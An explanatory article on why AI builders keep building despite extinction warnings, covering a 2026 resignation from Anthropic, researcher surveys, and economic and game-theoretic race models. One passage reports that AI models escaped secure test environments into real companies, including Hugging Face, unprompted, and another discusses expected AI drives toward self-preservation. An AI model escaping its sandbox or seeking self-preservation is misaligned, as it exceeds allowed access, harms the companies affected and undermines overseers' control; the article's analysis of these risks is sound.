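# The objection "if AI is so dangerous, why are AI researchers building it?"

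## What the objection says and what it assumes

"If AI is so dangerous, why are AI researchers building it?" is a common reply to the warning that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Many people who give this warning run or work for the companies that make the most capable AI systems. Listeners often conclude that the danger cannot be real, or that the people building AI do not believe in it. The question reached a mass audience after 8 September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

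### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from enormous amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the last four months at Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and does the research needed to make itself more capable. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private.

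Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him within about a day. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" in a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

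Hubinger's figure is what people in the field call a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to derive such a number. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that many serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero. People also attach their numbers to different outcomes. Hubinger was writing about the death of all humans. A year earlier, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

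Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. Staff there must stay six months before they own their shares, and he told the interviewer for Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months short of that. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the reporter Forlini (2026) counted the lost shares in his favour. They are fair but incomplete evidence that he means what he says, because he kept his equity in OpenAI, and talk that makes AI sound immensely powerful might conceivably raise the value of that too.

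Coxon anticipated the objection in the thread, writing "If they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" His answer differs by company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the reasons. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to skip steps. He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people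 justify pushing ahead.

### How people received it

The post passed 150 million views within two days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with much the same complaint, drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. The news outlet Zeteo collected alarmed posts from five more people then working at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

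Others were unimpressed. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Forlini complained that the thread was vague, since Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down and produced no documents. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom whose allies had orchestrated the publicity. Some critics saw the episode as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

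The size of the audience doesn't show who was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The public was also already receptive, since opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, partly over electricity bills.

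The puzzle that struck the public in 2026 had been visible for three years. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed it. All three kept working at the frontier, a word that covers both the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of making them. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote that hundreds of leading scientists, developers and public figures had warned of human extinction.

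### Three claims in one question

People who ask why the builders are building it may have any of these in mind:

1. They are building it, so the risk is not real.
2. They are building it, so they do not believe in the risk.
3. If they do believe in the risk, they ought to stop.

Whether the risk is real depends on what AI systems will be able to do and whether anyone will be able to control them. The evidence for whether the thousands of people building AI believe in the risk is what they say, in public and in private, and what they give up or keep. Whether they ought to stop is a moral question, which facts about the technology and the people can inform but not settle.

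Commentators on the Coxon affair differed in how they combined views on whether the builders are sincere and whether the danger is real. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, believes the Anthropic staff are sincere and condemns them for carrying on, but doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks a substantial group of employees at the frontier companies, though perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views, but he considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. Goertzel is suspicious of the publicity but finds Coxon's fear sincere. None of these writers infers from the builders' conduct that they are bluffing, or needs them to be bluffing in order to doubt the danger.

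### The argument from conduct to safety

The claim that the risk is not real, because people are building the thing, is the most ambitious of the three. It is also the one that people most often leave half-stated. Written out, it needs something like the following:

1. If AI posed a serious risk of catastrophe, the builders would recognise it.
2. Builders who recognised such a risk, and could reduce it by stopping, would stop.
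3. A builder who stopped would reduce the risk.
4. The builders have not stopped.
5. Therefore AI does not pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

The argument is valid. If stopping would help, and people who saw a danger would therefore stop, then the fact that nobody has stopped means that the researchers see no danger. If they would have seen any danger that existed, then there is none. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, and each premise would take a different kind of evidence to refute.

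Surveys of AI researchers and their record as forecasters are the natural test of whether builders would recognise the risk. Building a system and predicting what its successors will do are different skills. Lambert grants that people inside these companies have repeatedly been right about the pace of progress, but he also finds many of them out of touch, working with what he calls a religious energy, and he expects that to distort their forecasts toward alarm. That is a problem for the objection, which relies on the builders being calm. Coxon, by contrast, remarks that many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes. If so, someone can work on the technology every day and miss what a colleague thinks is obvious.

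Testing the assumption that builders would act on a danger they recognised requires evidence about their motives, such as the reasons they give, the money they stand to make and what they have turned down. There was a very small test in September 2026, when Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all reported much the same belief about extinction, but one of them left and two stayed. Unless two of the three were lying, the belief does not determine whether someone stays. Acting on a danger also need not mean stopping. Hubinger's job is to find ways of aligning AI systems, and someone in that position may think that staying is the way to act on the risk. If he thinks so and is wrong, he has misjudged what helps, which doesn't show that he sees nothing to worry about.

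The evidence on whether one builder's stopping would make a difference comes from models of competition and from what companies have done when a rival slowed down. The Next Web described the situation as a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone, because a rival would press ahead. Builders act on their own view of whether stopping would help, which could be mistaken or self-serving. The effect also depends on who stops. A researcher who resigns removes one worker, a company that halts gives up its place at the frontier, and an agreement among all the companies would change the situation for each of them. Coxon is hopeful about such agreements between American companies, and thinks preventing a global race may take a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that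 a company would achieve much by halting alone.

The argument also relies on an intermediate claim, that the builders do not recognise a serious risk, to conclude that there is none. Several builders have now said in public that they do recognise one. An objector has to explain those statements away, usually as marketing. A subtler explanation is that the belief is shallow, and that people assent to it when asked but do not otherwise live by it. Coxon's own description of OpenAI comes close to this.

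### Why disbelief would not show that AI is safe

Even if an objector proved that the builders privately think the danger is nonsense, that would only establish what the builders believe. Whether an AI system escapes human control depends on its capabilities, how well alignment methods work, and whether people can shut it down in time. The builders' opinions do not change any of these, except that unworried people take fewer precautions, which would increase the danger.

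AI researchers' decision to keep building is still evidence about the danger, but it is indirect. The state of the technology influences what they believe, and their beliefs influence what they do, but so do salaries, rivals and curiosity. How much an observer can learn from their decision depends on how differently they would behave if the danger were real. If they would probably keep building either way, an observer can learn very little from it.

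Evidence about the systems themselves is more relevant. Marks mentioned that models from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Newport thinks the same events show a narrow problem. He says the agents involved had hacking tools, few or no safety checks and days of running time without supervision, whereas OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. The two men disagree about AI risk, and neither needs a theory of anyone's motives to argue his side.

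The same caution applies to people who are impressed by the builders' fear. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that he can testify to what people at the two companies are thinking. But Marcus regards some of what Coxon says about whether those people are right as speculative or outside his expertise. Sincere insiders are worth listening to, since they see models before the public does, but they can still be mistaken.

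### The claim that they ought to stop

Unlike the other two claims, "If they believe it, they ought to stop" takes the builders' belief as given and is an objection to what they do about it. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Newport wants the companies to stop developing the most hazardous kind of agent, and says they could do so with almost no effect on their projected revenue. Coxon argues that rushing to solve alignment would require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course is available.

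In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you would do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions for it changes the answer. He says he has no confident answer, but he holds that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. On that view, a builder could be wrong to carry on as now but not clearly obliged to quit.

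This moral complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk is not real, although people often make both together. Anyone who infers safety from the builders' conduct has to trust them to stop if they saw a serious danger, but accusing them of gambling with other people's lives implies that they see the danger and have not stopped. A more convincing accusation therefore makes their continued work weaker evidence that AI is safe.

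## How much risk AI researchers believe there is

The objection assumes that the researchers building AI would recognise a serious danger if there was one. It is most persuasive if they agree about how dangerous AI is, because their decision to keep building it would then reflect a shared judgment. Surveys of AI researchers show no such agreement. In the largest survey to ask for a probability, most respondents put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction at 5% or more, but individual answers varied enormously. Few of the people who answer such surveys work on the most advanced systems.

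### The 2023 survey of published researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 to take a survey, and 2,778 did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

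Other respondents, chosen at random, answered variants of the question. One group of 661 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that the same outcome would result from humans being unable to control AI. This is inconsistent with the lower median for the original question, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Perhaps naming a particular cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Across four questions about outcomes this bad, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

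They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the difference could also come from the sample or the wording of the question. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, but in October 2025 lead researcher Katja Grace still listed the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its methods.

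### The dispute over bias and wording

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and alarmed researchers may have been more likely to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions never specified how AI was supposed to kill everyone. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

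AI Impacts has good answers to the concern that people worried about risk were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, which gave people with no strong opinion a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, a figure that activists can't have produced.

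Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to a question on the long-run effects of human-level AI. The questions specifically about extinction contain no such assumption, and their median answers were 5% or 10%. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and this complaint is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that small changes in wording change the answers a lot. Respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also cite a 2022 exercise in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

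So the 5% figure is a poor measure of the danger, but it is much better evidence of what researchers believe. It contradicts the idea that everyone who understands the technology dismisses the risk.

### Tools and agents

Some of the disagreement seems to come from different expectations about what advanced AI will be like. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Experts who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

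Field asked respondents to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The industry average is a little above neutral, and the same people mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They seem mildly sceptical of the risks rather than confident that AI is safe.

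The less concerned experts also knew less about the arguments. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Among experts who knew the literature on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

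Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. It could equally be that people who find a worry plausible are more likely to read about it. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. When Field gave participants short passages on AI risk, their views barely changed.

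The survey was small, and about 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Judging from the shares he reports, he compared at most about 18 industry staff with 10 safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported his study, so their familiarity with its vocabulary is to be expected.

### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

A team at University College London thought that asking researchers for probabilities was a mistake because it hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the replies by hand and reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%,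 followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

This survey asked researchers about their greatest worry, so it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss extinction, though journalists and critics of AI safety can easily read it that way. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of misinformation is nearly certain might well answer "misinformation". In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers regard extinction as a real possibility but seldom think about it.

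The London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than the survey they criticise. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited.

At the other extreme, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the question covered every cause, including nuclear war. The organisers acknowledged that the respondents had already decided to spend their careers on such risks. Their median is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

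### Who becomes a builder

None of these surveys separates out staff at frontier AI companies. In the London sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The rest worked in industry or government, and "industry" covers anyone who applies machine learning at any firm. The little evidence on industry as a whole is mixed. Industry respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of at least 5%, as did the other groups. In the London survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks.

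Even a perfect survey of staff at frontier labs would be a biased guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe, because people choose where to work partly based on their beliefs. Suppose half of all AI researchers think the risk is negligible and half think it is grave, and the unworried half are three times as likely to take a job at a frontier lab. Three quarters of the labs' researchers would then be unworried, even though the field was evenly split. That majority would reflect who chose to work there, so it would not be good evidence that experts in general are unworried.

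The same selection affects the accuracy of builders' estimates. If researchers' estimates scatter around the true risk, and those with low estimates are the most willing to build AI, then builders will underestimate the risk on average. Resignations such as Coxon's add to this bias by removing worried people from the group.

Selection also works in the other direction. Anthropic recruits people who want to work on safety, and Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned suggests that worried employees can still be promoted there. The mix of opinion probably differs a lot between companies.

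### Proceeding at 10% to 25%

Some builders accept that the risk is large. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That range is not for extinction alone, and it includes misuse by people and conflict between nations as well as failures of the AI itself. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, and calls that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

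Researchers can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and keep building it if the expected benefits are large enough. Many seem to think this way. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the London survey, 54% of researchers thought AI's benefits exceed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025).

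In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examined how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. He imagined a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. He valued a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption. At the start, another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%, so the planner runs it. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

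How soon that point arrives depends on γ, the parameter economists use to describe how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years the planner runs the AI | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total extinction risk accepted |
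|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The planner therefore accepts either a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of extinction, depending on a number that has nothing to do with AI. If the annual risk were 2%, the expected loss would exceed the gain from the outset, so the planner would never start.

γ matters so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a person today is at 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite wealth would bring them only to 7. Even a one-off gamble on infinite wealth would then be worth taking only if the chance of extinction was below one in seven, or about 14%. If Amodei's whole range stood for extinction, that threshold would fall between its lower and upper ends, so the gamble would be worth taking only at the lower end.

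Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider set of scenarios in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner in their model would pay a lot to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk remained. This result changes only when they assume that wellbeing can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

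Jones found that his planner would take considerably larger risks if AI also cut death rates, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does. Someone building AI who expects it to cure most diseases can therefore defend a larger risk than someone who expects it only to speed up growth.

### Bridges and consent

A common reply is that no other engineering field accepts such odds. Engineers who follow the European structural code, EN 1990, aim for a structure of ordinary importance to have roughly a 7 in 100,000 chance of failing over 50 years. A 10% risk is more than a thousand times higher, and a bridge collapse kills only people on or near the bridge.

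The engineers' target is based on long experience of how steel and concrete fail, while p(doom) estimates have no such record behind them. The comparison therefore can't show that 10% is the right figure for AI, but it does show how far someone who sincerely believes that figure and builds AI anyway has departed from ordinary engineering practice. Bridge designers can't relax the code for a crossing they judge exceptionally useful, which counts against the argument that AI's builders may accept more risk because AI offers enormous benefits and a bridge only modest ones.

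The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it either. Jones's planner gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Builders are not required to do this, and they stand to receive an unusually large share of the rewards, including the money. Some evidence also suggests that the public would weigh the risks and benefits differently. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, about three times the share among researchers.

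Voters and courts have some control over the risks that governments impose on people without asking each of them, such as when they license power stations and chemical plants. They have much less control over a company's private judgment that a 10% chance of catastrophe is worth taking. The AI builders' best answer is that a rival may build the same AI if they quit, whereas a bridge doesn't get built if its engineers quit.

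## Whether a company would race toward a disaster that would also destroy it

The objection assumes that builders who saw a serious danger would stop, which seems especially likely if the disaster would also kill them or at least end their company. But what a company gains by stopping depends on what its rivals do next. Researchers call it "race dynamics" when each developer speeds up or skips precautions because it expects rivals to do so. Several have modelled this, and in each model, companies that believe in the danger and would suffer from it still race under some conditions.

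### Two labs that would both rather slow down

Suppose two equally matched labs are competing to build a very powerful AI, and each can either race or slow down. The winner gets 100 and the loser 20, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get nothing.

If both labs race, the chance of disaster is 20% and each lab is equally likely to win, so each expects 80% of 60, or 48. If only one races, it is sure to win and the chance of disaster falls only to 18%, so it expects 82 and the other lab expects 16.4. If both slow down, the chance of disaster is 5% and each expects 57.

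| A lab's expected result | Its rival races | Its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 48 | 82 |
| It slows down | 16.4 | 57 |

Each lab does better by racing in both columns, so both race and expect 48, although both would prefer the 57 they could get by slowing down together. Both know that racing carries a one-in-five chance of ruin, so an observer would be wrong to take their racing as a sign that they think AI is safe.

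A self-interested lab would slow down alone only if the chance of disaster were very high. If its rival races, a lab that slows down gets at most 20, even if slowing down removes all the danger. If both race, it gets 60 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, which is less than 20 only if the chance of disaster is above two thirds. In the example, slowing down alone reduces the risk by only a tenth, so the chance of disaster would have to be above about 95%.

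These results depend on the assumption that a disaster is only a little worse for a lab than losing the race. Suppose instead that the harm to each lab is 500. A lab would then slow down if its rival did (a payoff of 32 against −8), but would still race if its rival raced (−52 against −74). Only when the harm reaches nearly 1,600 would a lab slow down whatever its rival did. A lab that fears disaster may therefore still race unless it trusts its rival to slow down too.

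### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of this kind of race. In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winning team's precautions. The teams' choices form an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

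Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Suppose too that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. The equilibrium chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams can see each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who knows its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

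### When profit-seeking firms would hold back

The teams in that model choose their precautions once, but real companies can watch one another and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that can do this and care only about profit would hold back without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends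 both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, existing systems remain hazardous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at top speed, and its rival's development at top speed reduces them at rate β, which is smaller. When both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. They can instead pace, which here means developing exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Their profits then grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. Pacing is worth more to them than racing when:

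effective hazard > (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing.

Suppose, using invented annual figures, that α is 30%, β is 20% and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Joint racing brings 10% growth a year and pacing brings 5%, so pacing is worth more only if the effective hazard is above 5% a year. Hubinger's estimate of a chance above 10% within a decade is a little over 1% a year if spread evenly, so two firms that believed a figure like that and cared only about profit would race.

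Above a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, even a leader whose rival never slows would gain by slowing down for a while. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up some of its own growth while its rival keeps advancing, so it loses more than it would if both slowed. The two cutoffs create three regions.

| Effective hazard | With the invented numbers | What the firms can settle into |
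|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

Firms in the middle region can get stuck racing even when both would do better by pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Measured against current profits, pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each of two tied firms, and racing forever is worth 0.345. If one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing straight away. If the rival would join it in pacing, slowing down would be worth about 0.37. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

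Even in the top region, the firms race on if they start far enough above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to danger for too long. Faster safety research and more patience about profits make pacing easier to sustain.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. A firm can then speed up secretly and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. When the hazard is in the middle region and never rises past the higher cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Outside evaluators who reported on companies' internal models could shorten that delay. Information helps sustain pacing here because firms can use it to respond to cheating. It increased the danger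 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams could use it only to judge how close the race was.

Firms must also trust each other to be rational. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model in which stopping is permanent, each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. The paper studies a case in which each firm would stop if it knew the other would. If trust is low enough, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting faster that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

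Continued racing is therefore evidence that firms don't believe in the danger only if a believer would see a high hazard, and the firms are rational, trust each other to be rational, and can see what the others are doing. Even then, it would reveal little about moderate beliefs. With the invented numbers, the higher cutoff of 15% a year amounts to a 78% chance of disaster within ten years, so firms that race under ideal conditions might think there is no risk, or that disaster is more likely than not.

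Real builders also have reasons to hold back that the firms in these models lack, such as not wanting to kill people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to harm to others. The models show that a builder who believes in the danger could still race, but other evidence is needed to show that any particular builder believes in it.

### Whether a worse disaster would deter them

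In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference to the race. This is a reply to the objection that no sane company would risk extinction for profit. In Tan's model, two players are deciding whether to deploy an AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but both suffer the same loss if the AI is misaligned. Since the expected loss is the same for the leader and the follower, it cancels out when a player compares the two positions.

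Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and gives the follower nothing. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 12.5. If a disaster costs 100, deployment is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Raising the cost of disaster to 1,000 moves the upper end to 262.5 but leaves the lower end at 12.5. A player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to go first, and this extra incentive grows with the cost of disaster.

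The cancellation assumes that if the player doesn't deploy, the rival will deploy at the same moment, so the comparison excludes the possibility that neither deploys. That may fairly describe the last days of a race, but it leaves out the earlier stages, when both sides could still agree to wait.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that possibility and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models states that can either pause, which removes the danger from their own development, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control is small compared with the advantage of winning, both race. If it is large enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

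A mutual pause is therefore possible if governments come to fear catastrophe more than defeat. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. The letters and polls are better evidence of what scientists and voters think than of what a government would do in a crisis. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

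### What the companies did in 2026

Company leaders' descriptions of their own position resemble these models. Fudenberg and Koh report that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

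On 4 June Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. It did not offer to pause alone, saying this would only change who was in the lead. Quartz reported that Anthropic wanted several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The company warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed that week to sell shares to the public. It had also withdrawn a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, saying the political climate now favored national competitiveness over precaution.

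In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. As Nolan notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

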